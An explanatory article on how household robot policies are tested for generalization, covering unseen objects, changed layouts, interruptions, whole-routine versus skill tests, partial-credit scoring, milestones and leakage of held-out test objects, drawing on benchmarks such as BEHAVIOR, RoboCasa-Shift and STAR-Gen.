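# Testing household robot routines on unseen objects, changed layouts and interruptions before deployment

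## What is a household routine, and what does it mean to test one for generalization?

A household robot does chores in a home, such as tidying a room, folding towels or making a bed. Each of these chores is a routine, a complete job made up of several steps that depend on one another. Most commercial robots do simpler work in factories and warehouses. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) points out that the objects there and their places stay the same from day to day. Different homes have different objects in different places, and the people and pets who live in them keep moving things.

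Generalization is the ability to do a job correctly in conditions that differ from those in training. To test a routine for it, developers run the whole job many times under deliberately changed conditions and count how often it succeeds.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested in 30 homes whether a robot could put every toy in a living room into a basket. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the company's rules. There are 13 to 15 toys scattered over the floor, the sofa and the table, and the robot has at most a minute for each toy. It gets no partial credit, and the attempt fails if a person steps in for safety.

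### From camera image to movement and back

The program that controls such a robot is called a policy. It takes camera images, other sensor readings and an instruction as input and outputs movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which are built on a large neural network that handles images and words together. One of these, π0.5, works in two stages. It first uses the current image and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" to produce the next step in words ("pick up the pillow"). It then turns that step into a batch of 50 small joint movements, which together last one second.

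A robot in the living room is instructed to put the toys in the basket. Its camera image shows a rug, a red block, a stuffed rabbit and a corner of the basket. From this image, the policy produces "pick up the red block" and a batch of movements lasting one second. The arm starts towards the block, and the policy uses a new image, in which the gripper is closer, to compute the next second of movement. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the option of carrying out only the first part of each batch before taking another image and computing again. With a limit of one minute per toy, the robot has 840 seconds to put away 14 toys, so if it works in one-second batches, it could go round the loop 840 times in a single attempt.

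Between images, the robot works from old information. If someone kicks the block away just after an image is taken, the arm keeps moving towards an empty patch of rug until the policy receives a new image. A policy that receives only the current image also has no record of the rabbit once a chair hides it from the camera, which is one reason to give some policies a short history of images as well.

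### What a policy learns from demonstrations

Nobody writes down rules for picking up a stuffed rabbit. Developers collect demonstrations instead: a person operates the robot through the job while a computer records the images and the matching movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lays out the basic method, behaviour cloning, as an ordinary exercise in fitting a model to data. The developer gathers the demonstrations, picks a network, picks a measure of error and adjusts the network until the error is small. In symbols, training looks for the network settings θ that minimise

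average of error(π_θ(o), a) over all recorded pairs (o, a)

where o is what the robot's sensors and instruction supplied at one moment, a is the movement that the demonstrator made, and π_θ(o) is the movement that the policy would make.

That formula has no term for the reason behind a movement. Suppose that in every demonstration the red block lay beside the left leg of the sofa. A policy that finds the block in the image and reaches for it would fit the training data no better than one that reaches for the sofa leg whenever the instruction mentions a block. Both would succeed in the training room, so someone has to move the block to tell them apart.

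Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, ran a similar test on a real robot arm. They trained a policy on 400 demonstrations that all used one layout, or arrangement of the things around the robot. It succeeded in 40 of 40 attempts under familiar conditions but only 3 of 40 when the positions were new. When they spread the same number of demonstrations over four layouts, success at new positions rose to 30 of 40, and to 35 of 40 when they also trained on matching demonstrations from different layouts side by side. Although one arm at a workstation is very different from a room full of toys, the result shows that a perfect score in the training set-up doesn't rule out failure at other positions.

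Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) show this kind of failure in simulation. In *LIBERO-PRO*, they altered LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went through the grasp where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. Policies that had scored above 90% on the original tasks nearly collapsed when objects changed position.

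It is less clear how literally to take the word "memorised", because Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 does follow a target that has shifted by 10 centimetres, but it can go for the wrong object. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked whichever object was now in the familiar slot in all nine attempts and ignored the one named in the instruction. Across 381 simulated attempts of this kind, 69% followed a pattern from training and only 4% broke down into movement without a coherent path, so a robot with this fault can look competent while doing the wrong thing.

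Newer policies do not necessarily replay old movements. *RageVLA* (2026) reports one that succeeds in 96.5% of simulated attempts even after objects swap places. Giving it false object positions, with the images unchanged, cut its success rate in the original layouts to 21.5%. A policy that only replayed old movements should have done well in that test, so the drop is decent evidence that this one uses the positions.

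A routine can also fail when nothing in the room has changed. Suppose the gripper closes slightly off-centre and the rabbit ends up hanging by one ear over the rim of the basket. The demonstrator hardly ever produced that camera image, so the training data offer little guidance on what to do next. The robot's next movement is then more likely to be wrong and to lead to an image even less like the training data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such errors compound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that a small error on recorded data is not enough and that developers have to let the robot carry out the full task.

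### The terms of a test

A trial is one attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or a time limit. (Papers also call it a rollout or an episode.) Testers need a success criterion before the first trial, and its wording matters more than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues use a function G that takes the state of the scene and returns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A policy's score is then

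P(G(s_t) = 1 at some time t ≤ H)

where s_t is the state at time t and H is the time limit. For the toys, G returns 1 once all 14 are in the basket.

This kind of function depends on a single snapshot. The snapshot of the basket looks the same even if the robot broke a lamp on the way or a person handed it the last toy. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines success over the whole sequence of states and actions, so the definition can include rules about what happened along the way. Figure's one minute per toy and its ban on safety interventions are examples of such rules.

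Held-out objects, rooms or homes are those that developers keep out of the training data for testing. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was trained and those in which it is used. A new home causes one, and so does the rabbit on the rim, a situation the robot itself created.

Gao and colleagues sort planned shifts by whether they alter the images, the instruction, the movement that the job requires, or some combination of these. Changing a basket's colour alters only the image, while moving it across the room also alters the movement. An average score can hide this difference. *RageVLA* reports that an earlier policy, X-VLA, scored 46% overall, but its success rate was 88% where only the objects' appearance or the wording changed and 4% where objects moved or the task itself changed.

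"Zero-shot" is the term newcomers are most likely to misunderstand. It means that the robot was tested in a new place or on new objects, and that nobody collected data or adjusted the policy there. The robot may already have learned the task itself. Figure's robot, for example, had learned to collect toys in other locations, but the homes and toys in the test were new. A reader who thinks "zero-shot" means the robot had never learned to tidy will greatly overrate the result.

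### Four kinds of evidence

An edited video shows that a robot did the job at least once, but it could look the same whether the robot succeeds every time or needed twenty takes. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a humanoid scoops blocks into a bin, tosses a pillow onto a couch and switches off the television with the remote. Figure lists these skills but doesn't say how many attempts the robot made. In another Figure video, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes. The Decoder noted that there was no data on error rates.

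Repeated trials in a familiar room let the developer calculate a success rate. If the robot fills the basket in 18 of 20 attempts, the rate is 90%, and the developer has two failures to study. As the arm with 40 successes in 40 attempts showed, these trials don't measure how often the robot would succeed in another house.

Testing a routine for generalization means running trials under planned changes. The tester keeps the policy, the job and the success criterion fixed and changes something known, such as the toys or the position of the sofa. The drop in success rate from the familiar room is an estimate of that change's effect. Comparing results between laboratories is hard because each group picks its own changes and often says little about why. Gao and colleagues call the field the "Wild West". They propose a common list of 22 kinds of change and covered 14 of them in more than 1,600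 trials on real robots.

Use in customers' homes exposes a routine to conditions that no tester thought of, and to wear and people's boredom over time. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) suggests asking how long a robot can keep working before someone has to step in. Months of ordinary use would give the most direct answer, but this evidence is also the hardest to interpret. For example, the company 1X is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, with its first US deliveries planned for 2026. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, owners can book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated jobs. If the floor in such a home is tidy, the policy, the expert or both may have tidied it, and only a record of each human intervention can show which.

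### New objects, new layouts and interruptions

Planned changes for a household routine fall into three groups, and the toy-collecting robot can meet each of them separately.

Suppose first that the tester replaces all 14 toys but leaves the living room as it was in training. The policy has to recognise a knitted octopus as a toy and leave a cushion alone, and the gripper has to grasp unfamiliar shapes. Weight matters too. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made familiar containers heavier in simulation and signalled the change in the image or the instruction. Most of the six policies lifted the heavier objects the same way as the light ones, and success fell. In one example, a mug whose mass was raised from 16.5 to 186.1 grams fell from the gripper. A solid wooden train that looks like a hollow plastic one could slip from the gripper in the same way.

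In a test of a changed layout, the toys are the same, but the sofa has moved, the basket is in the hallway, or the robot is in another house. The robot has to find a way between the furniture, choose where to stand and reach under a table lower than the one it trained with. Its cameras also show familiar things from unfamiliar angles. Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, describe current policies as brittle when the viewpoint changes, and *VLS* (2026) reports sharp drops in performance after even mild changes in clutter, supporting surfaces or arrangement.

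An interruption is an event during the trial. The toys and the room match the training data, and the first image shows nothing unusual. Then, while the arm is carrying the red block, someone pushes the basket half a metre to the left, or a child takes the rabbit back out. The robot has to notice the change, adjust and still finish the job, which may mean repeating a completed step. Physical Intelligence calls its policies reactive and shows videos of people interfering with the robot during a task, but gives no success rate for these cases. A new image every second should help the robot respond to the moved basket, which is in plain view. It helps much less with the rabbit if the robot is facing the other way when the child takes it.

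In a real home these demands occur together, since a new house also has different toys and different children. A failure rate alone from such a house therefore gives the developer little idea of which ability is missing. Improving one ability can also leave another unchanged, as Chen and colleagues found in simulation after they varied the places in their training data. When an instruction named a new destination, the original policy put the bowl in the old place in 29 of 30 attempts, and the retrained policy did so in 3 of 30. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that part of the training data had been about a bowl.

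## Why test the whole routine and not each skill separately?

The toy-collecting robot finds a toy, grasps it, carries it to the basket and lets go, and it repeats these skills many times. Testing one grasp takes seconds and testing the whole room takes up to 14 minutes, so it would save time to measure only the grasp and calculate how the whole routine would perform.

Suppose that a grasp succeeds 80% of the time, that the robot may try once more after a miss, and that carrying and dropping never go wrong. The robot then loses a toy only if it misses twice in a row, so each toy reaches the basket with probability

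1 − 0.2² = 0.96

and all 14 toys reach it with probability

0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56

A robot that deals correctly with 96% of toys would therefore put all 14 toys in the basket in little more than half of its trials. Without the retry, the figure would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. For the whole routine to work 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.93% of toys (the fourteenth root of 0.99), or fail with roughly one in 1,400. Even with a retry for every toy, each grasp would have to succeed about 97.3% of the time.

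### When the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying these numbers is correct only if the attempts are independent, but in a real room a miss often changes the odds of what follows.

Retries are the weakest part of the calculation. A robot that missed the red block because it misjudged the distance will probably misjudge it again. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of a real robot that makes pour-over coffee. When the same policy retried two failed steps involving the paper filter, it succeeded in only 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. If second attempts at toys succeeded 14% of the time, the success rate per toy would be 82.8% and the robot would fill the basket about 7% of the time, not 56%. The developers then added a small network that uses the history of the failed attempt, and retries succeeded in 94 and 82 of 100 trials. If retries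 at toys succeeded 94% of the time, the robot would fill the basket about 84% of the time. Coffee filters are harder to handle than stuffed toys, so these results only illustrate how much depends on the second attempt.

An early error can also make much later steps harder or impossible. If the gripper knocks over the basket while dropping in the third toy, the remaining 11 toys become harder to put away, and a toy that rolls under the sofa may be permanently out of reach.

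Other departures from independence help the robot, such as being able to go back for a toy it failed to pick up. If each attempt takes 42 seconds, the robot can make 20 attempts in the 14 minutes that Figure's rules allow. It needs 14 successes, and at 80% per attempt it has about a 91% chance of getting them. If each attempt takes 60 seconds, it can make only 14 attempts, all of which must succeed, and the chance drops back to 4%. An untimed grasp test would give 80% at either speed.

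Successes also tend to cluster in easier rooms. If the robot never lost a toy in half of the rooms and succeeded with 92% of toys in the other half, the average would still be 96% per toy, but the robot would now fill the basket in about 66% of trials.

Robot policies can succeed much less often on whole jobs than on single skills. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) tested the same policies on both in simulated kitchens. GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, succeeded in 43.0% of trials on single-skill tasks such as opening a drawer. It succeeded in 9.6% on sequences of skills included in its training and 4.4% on new sequences. π0.5 succeeded in 39.6%, 7.1% and 1.2%, respectively. If each step succeeded independently 43% of the time, a two-step sequence would succeed 18% of the time and a three-step sequence 8%. The sequences included in training had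 between 2 and 15 steps, so 9.6% is not surprising. However, the single-skill tasks were not the exact components of the sequences, so the comparison can't confirm that success rates multiply in this way.

### Faults that appear only in a complete run

The tester chooses the starting position in a grasp test, but each step in a routine starts wherever the previous one ended. The robot may pass the grasp test by lifting the rabbit by one ear, then fail to get the dangling body over the rim of the basket. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes the same problem when a robot regains hold of an object, but in an orientation that prevents it from putting the object down correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, point to an experiment in which an AI agent strung together skills learned by π0.5, and completing one skill did not necessarily create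 the conditions the next one needed.

The robot can also undo its own work, for example when its sleeve of cables catches on a toy train in the basket and drags the train back onto the rug. A test that ends once the train is in the basket would miss this.

Another group of faults involves memory. A closed toy chest looks the same before and after the robot has filled it, so a policy that works only from the current image may skip the job or start it again. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, written by the winners of a 2025 competition in simulated housework, lists such look-alike situations among their main difficulties. One remedy is to give the policy a running record of its progress, but the record can be wrong. The robot repeats a step if the record lags behind and skips one if it runs ahead. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted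 such records during training so that the policy would learn to repair them. As they also point out, a robot can carry out the wrong step perfectly, and a test of that skill alone would count this as a success.

It is less clear how much more accurate tracking helps. He and colleagues compared two ways of telling their policy which stage of the job it had reached. The policy completed 25.2% of tasks when the stage was based on elapsed time and 26.9% when it was estimated from camera images. The gain is small across 100 tasks, and elapsed time already serves as a crude substitute for memory.

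Small delays also add up. In a routine with 40 movements, a five-second pause before each one makes the routine more than three minutes longer. A developer who tests the movements separately may never notice the total delay.

### All-or-nothing success and partial credit

The largest recent set of results on complete household jobs comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which in 2026 had 100 full-length tasks in seven simulated scenes. Human operators averaged just under six minutes per task when recording the demonstrations. A policy gets one and a half times the average human time for each task.

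There are two ways to score these jobs. All-or-nothing scoring counts a trial as a success only if every condition holds, as in Figure's toy test. Partial credit is the share of the job that the robot completed. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* uses a partial-credit measure called the Q-score, which is the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot meets. Where a task allows several acceptable end states, the organisers use the one that fits best. They rank entries by Q-score because they consider it a smoother and more reliable way to compare them than a yes-or-no result.

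The two measures can look very different for the same robot. He and colleagues, who came second in 2026, ran each task three times from ten starting situations. These are some of their own results on the public version of the test:

| Task | Average partial credit | Complete successes in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 1.00 | 30 |
| Putting away toys | 0.89 | 13 |
| Collecting children's toys | 0.84 | 11 |
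| Sorting vegetables | 0.71 | 1 |
| Turning on radio | 0.67 | 20 |
| Picking up toys | 0.45 | 0 |

The robot earns slightly more partial credit for sorting vegetables than for turning on a radio, but it finished the vegetable task in 1 of 30 trials and the radio task in 20. An average of 0.89 for putting away toys could come from a robot that nearly always leaves one toy behind, or from one that clears most rooms and does nothing in a few. The owner of the first robot has to check the floor every time. Weighting every part of a task equally also hides how serious a failure is. In the challenge's "Clean up broken glass" task, leaving one piece in a room with a toddler is dangerous even if the robot earns 90% of the credit.

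All-or-nothing scoring, by contrast, can hide partial progress. In "Picking up toys", the robot completed none of its 30 trials, although it met almost half of the conditions. If a new version met 80% of them but still never finished, the success rate would stay at zero and the developer would see no improvement. The choice of measure can also change which team ranks higher. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, SimpleAI Robot completed 14.0% of the public trials and the Robot Learning Collective completed 11.2%, but SimpleAI Robot had the lower Q-score, at 0.19 against 0.26.

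For final rankings, the organisers run the leading policies on starting situations that the teams haven't seen. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of these trials, with a Q-score of 0.26. The 2026 winner, The North Star, completed 48.2%, with a Q-score of 0.683. The later challenge had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit, so He and colleagues warn against comparing the years directly. On the 50 tasks that both years share, their own system completed 38.1% of the public trials, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, which had more time. This is rapid progress for one year, but the best system still fails to complete more than half of the final trials.

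Repeating a trial and keeping the best result would make these numbers much higher. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid this and allow only one trial per starting situation. He and colleagues found that taking the best result for each starting situation from all their past evaluations raised success from about 41% to 79.5%. Those evaluations used different versions of the system, so no single robot achieved this. Still, the increase suggests that most failures happened in starting situations the system could handle at least once, but not consistently.

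A team's own results also need checking on hidden cases. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports 45.4% complete success on the public trials, but the official ranking lists an entry using the same method at 32.0% on the hidden trials. The two configurations may have differed. For He and colleagues, the two rates were nearly the same (40.9% and 41.2%).

Results on LongAct, a benchmark for planning long household jobs, also show that a system can get many parts of a job right but seldom finish the whole job. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 300 jobs, which are set in simulated homes with several rooms and have about nine goals each. One job is to put a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, bring coffee and turn on the lamp. At the end of a job, the benchmark checks the positions and states of the objects against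 a list of conditions. The best system, built around GPT-5, met 59.0% of the conditions but completed only 16.0% of the jobs.

A person who controlled the same simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse, and had the instructions at hand, met 92.9% of the conditions but completed only 66.7% of the jobs under all-or-nothing scoring. The system's 16% completion rate looks slightly less poor by comparison. Both results also fit the clustering described earlier. Nine independent goals, each met 59% of the time, would give a completion rate of about 1%, and at 93% the rate would be about 52%. Both the system and the person did better than that, probably because some jobs were easy throughout.

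LongAct leaves out much of what makes housework difficult for a robot. The system chooses commands such as "pick" and "open", the simulator carries them out, and the software receives correct object outlines and distances. A real robot that has to close its gripper on a mug could do worse. On the other hand, GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and a newer one could do better. In a self-evaluation cited by He et al., GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks under the official step limit, with one trial per task. The model also had to control the movements, and each task took an average of more than 400 minutes of computing and preparation.

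### Following a trial from milestone to milestone

Neither kind of score shows where in a routine the robot got stuck. For that, testers divide the job into milestones, intermediate results that they can check. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, did this for four simulated kitchen tasks. In one of them, the robot prepares a dirty pan for soaking. The milestones are:

1. the pan is in the sink
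2. the sponge is in the sink
3. the water is running

A program checks at every moment of the trial whether the robot has reached the current milestone. Once it has, the program records the time and moves on to the next milestone. If the robot has reached m of K milestones by the end, its progress is m/K, and milestone m + 1 is the first one it missed.

The program still counts a milestone if the robot later undoes it. If the robot puts the pan in the sink and then knocks it onto the floor, the pan still counts. For the toys, the program could record 14 out of 14 even if the gripper pulled the rabbit out again during the last drop and left it on the rug. A checklist at the end would give 13. Testers who keep both numbers can tell that the robot put the rabbit away and then undid the work, which needs a different fix from a missed grasp.

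Milestones also count only in a fixed order, so if the robot turns on the tap but drops the pan beside the sink, its recorded progress is zero, although one of the three conditions holds. In some trials of the pan task, the robot reached every milestone and still failed the official test for success. It may have undone something, or the official test may require something the milestones leave out, but the milestone record alone isn't enough to tell which.

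### What RoboCasa-Shift found

Wang and colleagues needed routines that worked before they could measure how changed conditions affect them, because a policy that already fails can't get worse. They fixed a list of 16 tasks in advance and ran GR00T N1.5 ten times on each under normal conditions. They dropped tasks with three or fewer successes and gave the others ten more trials. Only four tasks reached the required 12 successes out of 20: soaking the pan (15), rinsing the sink (14), stacking bowls in a cabinet (16) and washing lettuce (14). Loading the dishwasher succeeded 9 times, and getting toasted bread never succeeded. Rinsing the sink succeeded in all of its first ten trials but only four of the next ten, so a perfect score from a short test can be misleading.

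They then made four kinds of change, each at three strengths. They dimmed the light, turned the external cameras by up to 2, 6 or 10 degrees, moved the robot's starting position by a few centimetres and degrees, or blurred the camera images. Each task had 20 starting situations, and the policy was tested on each one under normal conditions and under each of the 12 changes, for 260 trials per task and 1,040 in total.

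Every changed trial had a matching normal trial with the same objects, starting state and random seed (the number that fixes the policy's random choices). Without a fixed seed, GR00T's movements vary from run to run even when nothing in the scene has changed. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the policy repeated the same sequence of actions when the seed was fixed, so they could attribute a different outcome to the change itself.

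The average success rate was 73.8% under normal conditions. Blur reduced it the most, to 55.0%, 22.5% and then zero as the blur got stronger. Shifts in the starting position reduced it less, to 47.5% at the greatest strength. Dimmer light made no clear difference. Success fell to 55.0% with camera changes of up to 6 degrees but was 60.0% with changes of up to 10, so a stronger change wasn't always worse.

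The smallest camera change left the average at exactly 73.8%. Even so, 8 of the 80 matched pairs had different outcomes. Four trials went from success to failure and four from failure to success. The reason for the unchanged average is easy to see from the formula

drop in success rate = (successes lost − successes gained) / number of pairs

which here gives (4 − 4) / 80 = 0. An owner might not care, since the robot finishes as many jobs as before. For a developer the eight pairs are a warning, because a camera turn of no more than two degrees decided the outcome in one trial out of ten. The policy was probably close to failure in many of the trials that it completed. Wang and colleagues rightly refuse to treat the four gains as a sign that the tilted camera is better.

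Milestones can also show differences between changes that lower the success rate by the same amount. The medium camera change and the mildest blur both lowered it by 0.188, a net loss of 15 trials out of 80. Among the trials that went from success to failure, 4 of 21 (19.0%) under the camera change stopped before the first milestone, compared with 8 of 22 (36.4%) under blur. This could mean that blur tends to stop the robot early while a turned camera more often causes trouble later, but with so few trials, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence that blur stops the robot early is much firmer for the strongest blur, under which all 59 newly failed trials ended before the first milestone.

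The fault may also have begun before the first missed milestone. A robot that sets the pan down badly may not fail until it tries to fit the sponge beside the pan.

These results come from one policy, GR00T, on four tasks in a simulator. Wang and colleagues tried two other policies, SmolVLA and π0, but these succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 normal trials, too few for a useful comparison. Because the tasks were screened, they are also among those GR00T does best. None of the changes involved a new object or moved furniture, and three of the four tasks didn't require the robot to drive around. For someone testing a tidying robot, the method of matched trials with milestones is therefore more useful than the percentages.

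### What separate skill tests are good for

Still, the time that complete runs take is a serious reason to test skills separately. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* estimates that 1,000 BEHAVIOR trials would take 1,275 hours one after another, and its developers needed a specially built system with eight graphics processors to finish them in 18 hours. A real robot can't be sped up this way. The routines that Cai and colleagues tested on real robots, which included cleaning a room and collecting laundry, took up to 12 minutes. At that length, a tester could run at most five trials an hour, not counting the time needed to mess up the room again between trials. In the same hour, the tester could watch 180 grasps of 20 seconds each.

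Skill tests also show more clearly how a robot performs at a known weak point. The coffee robot needs about four minutes per run. If it failed at the filter in one run out of five, the developers would need 500 complete runs, or over 33 hours, to see 100 failures there. By testing the two filter steps directly, they could compare the policy with and without the added network in 100 trials each. A bad result can also save a lot of time. A robot that grasps a toy 40% of the time and gets one retry has no realistic chance of picking up all 14 toys, so there is no need to test the full routine in a living room.

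Some newer skill tests deal with part of the handover problem. He et al. describe Behavior-Skill, which tests 34 kinds of skill starting from valid intermediate points in a job, and ManiUnit, which restores saved moments from the middle of a simulated task and varies the position of the robot's base and joints. A policy that can grasp only from one ideal position would do badly on these tests.

Even so, a tester has to choose the starting points for each skill test, and is unlikely to include a toy rabbit hanging over the rim of a container by its ear. Complete runs produce such situations without anyone having to think of them, and the tester can then save them as starting points for the next round of skill tests. A test of a single grasp also never shows the robot forgetting toys, undoing its own work or running out of time.

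A developer who runs both kinds of test can predict the routine's success rate from the skill results and compare it with the rate measured in complete runs. If the predicted rate from the grasp tests is 56% but the robot fills the basket in only 30% of many trials, something other than average grasp quality causes the 26-point gap. The cause could be handovers, bad retries, memory or time, and the developer can use the first missed milestone in each failed run to choose which recordings to watch.

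## How are objects held out, and what does success on unseen objects show?

Developers use "unseen objects" to mean very different things. One team may mean a second copy of a toy rabbit used in training, while another may mean a kind of toy that no robot in its training data ever touched.

Suppose the robot learned to put away one grey stuffed rabbit. The smallest change from training is to put the same rabbit in a new position, such as on its back under the table. A brown stuffed rabbit from another shop is a new item of a known kind. A rabbit made of hard plastic, or one nearly as large as the basket, needs a different grip. A toy accordion is a new kind of object, so the robot has to recognise it as a toy and find a way to hold it. A test can also keep the same toys but change the owner's wording, from "the rabbit" to "the toy with long ears" or "Emma's favourite".

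A camera image doesn't show that a toy belongs to Emma. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) addresses this problem by adding a program that looks for the owner's cup among similar ones and highlights it in the robot's camera image. Sometimes the program highlighted a look-alike, and the robot reached for the wrong cup. In other trials, the program highlighted the right cup, but the robot failed at a tight grasp or bumped into clutter.

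### The STAR-Gen taxonomy

Gao and colleagues' list of 22 changes, STAR-Gen, makes these distinctions more exact. The tester starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and changes one thing. STAR-Gen's labels for the three kinds of shift described earlier are visual (the image), semantic (the instruction) and behavioural (the required movement). Calling the carrot "the orange object" is a purely semantic change. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same is a purely behavioural change, which the robot can't detect until it lifts the carrot. Swapping the carrot for a courgette changes all three.

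In their first case study, Gao and colleagues tested three open-source vision-language-action models at a toy kitchen sink: OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The models first learned the base tasks from 10 or 50 demonstrations in the test scene. The team then ran each model five times on four base tasks and 55 changed versions, for 885 trials. Adding up the three models' results for two of the tasks gives:

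| Change | What it alters | Carrot on plate | Knife on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Same object, two new positions | image, movement | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Smaller item of the same kind | image, movement | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| New kind of object (a ball, a pizza) | image, instruction, movement | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Same object, described by colour | instruction | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
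| Same object, described by location | instruction | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

A small carrot was at least as hard for these models as a ball, so the degrees of novelty don't form a ladder on which each step is harder than the one before. (The gap between 2 and 4 successes could easily be luck, but the fall from 12 to 2 is much too large for that.)

The weakness on semantic changes is surprising, because all three models are built on networks trained on huge amounts of text. With a new verb, "lift carrot and place on plate", they succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, as often as with the original wording. But they never succeeded when the instruction referred to the carrot as the object on the counter, although it lay in its usual place. Success with one kind of new wording was also a poor predictor of success with another. Across models, success rates on different visual changes had an average correlation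 of 0.84, but for semantic changes the correlation was −0.07.

A larger language model might help. Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differed mainly in their language models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. Average success on semantic changes was 18% with the smaller model and 35% with the larger, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

These models date from 2024, and the second case study suggests that newer ones can do better. It tested a two-armed robot on longer tasks, such as folding a dress, with 17 base tasks, 68 changed versions and 390 trials. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device made more progress than two other policies. It could also follow instructions translated into another language, which the others almost entirely failed to do. Three of the six researchers work at Google DeepMind, so the company was partly testing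 its own product, and the training data are private.

### How test objects leak into training

A held-out object is only useful if no information about it reached the model, or the people who built it, before the test. Such early exposure is called leakage.

A held-out object may be nearly identical to one in the training data. For example, a developer may hold out a brown toy rabbit without noticing that the training data contain the same model in grey. Success with the brown rabbit then shows that the robot tolerates a new colour, which is much easier than handling a new toy.

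Pretraining makes it harder to check whether an object is really unseen. Most current policies start from a network trained on an enormous collection of images and text that outsiders usually can't search. For such a policy, "unseen" can at best mean that no robot in the training data handled the object, and the network may well have learned from thousands of pictures of it.

Leakage can also come from the choice of objects. If a developer tries 40 new toys and keeps the 20 that the robot can lift, the score will be far too high even if none of the 20 were in the training data. Gao and colleagues report that they adjusted their test scene until the public version of OpenVLA did reasonably well on the carrot and the knife, for the same good reason that Wang and colleagues screened their kitchen tasks. As a result, the scores on the unchanged tasks don't estimate how well OpenVLA would do in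 an ordinary kitchen. Gao and colleagues also warn that people can unintentionally bias a test when they choose its conditions, and they built a prototype in which an AI model proposes the changes from a photograph of the scene.

The last route, choosing a policy by its score on the test objects, is easy to overlook because nobody trains on those objects. Suppose a team has ten versions of a policy, each of which would succeed with 70% of new toys in the long run. The team tests every version on the same 20 held-out toys and reports the best score. If the outcomes are independent, that score will average about 17 out of 20, or 85%, through luck alone. On 20 fresh toys, the chosen version would average 70%.

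Most of the protection against leakage lies in doing things in the right order:

1. Choose the test objects before collecting any demonstrations, by a rule that doesn't depend on what the robot can lift, and lock them away.
2. Search the training data for them by name, by product and by similar images. Where nobody can search the pretraining data, say so next to the result.
3. Use a separate set of objects to compare versions of the policy.
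4. Freeze the chosen version, the time limit and the definition of success, then bring out the test objects.

If anyone changes the policy after seeing the results, the test objects become development objects, and the next claim about unseen objects requires new ones.

Publishing every outcome also helps. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark for real robot arms, keeps familiar and changed conditions in separate sets and lists each trial as a 1 or a 0. One policy, ACT, averaged 18% under familiar conditions and 8% under changed ones. The list shows that some of these averages rest on few trials. For example, ACT put a bowl on a coaster in none of five familiar trials and one of five changed ones. *VLA-REPLICA* ran each variant only once per policy because more than 800 trials had already taken over 20 hours.

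### The object experiment on π0.5

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on unseen objects in April 2025. In a kitchen that was new to it, the robot had to pick out one named object from five on the counter and put it in a drawer. The objects were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and a pair of safety goggles. The company says none of these kinds of object appeared in the training data.

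The testers always placed the named object farther away than the other four. A robot that ignored the instruction and chose at random would be right about 20% of the time, and one that grabbed whatever was nearest would do worse.

For comparison, the company ran similar trials with new items of familiar kinds, such as scissors and tongs for the drawer or a cup and a plate for the sink. It also trained versions of the model without certain parts of the data. Physical Intelligence gives these percentages:

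| Training data | Familiar kinds: chose the right object | Familiar kinds: put it away | Unfamiliar kinds: chose the right object | Unfamiliar kinds: put it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| Without web images and text | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| Without data from fixed arms in many other places | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

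Data from other kinds of robots mattered most. When trained without recordings of fixed arms in many other places, the robot put away the right unfamiliar object only 31% of the time, even though its training still included about 400 hours of data from mobile robots like itself.

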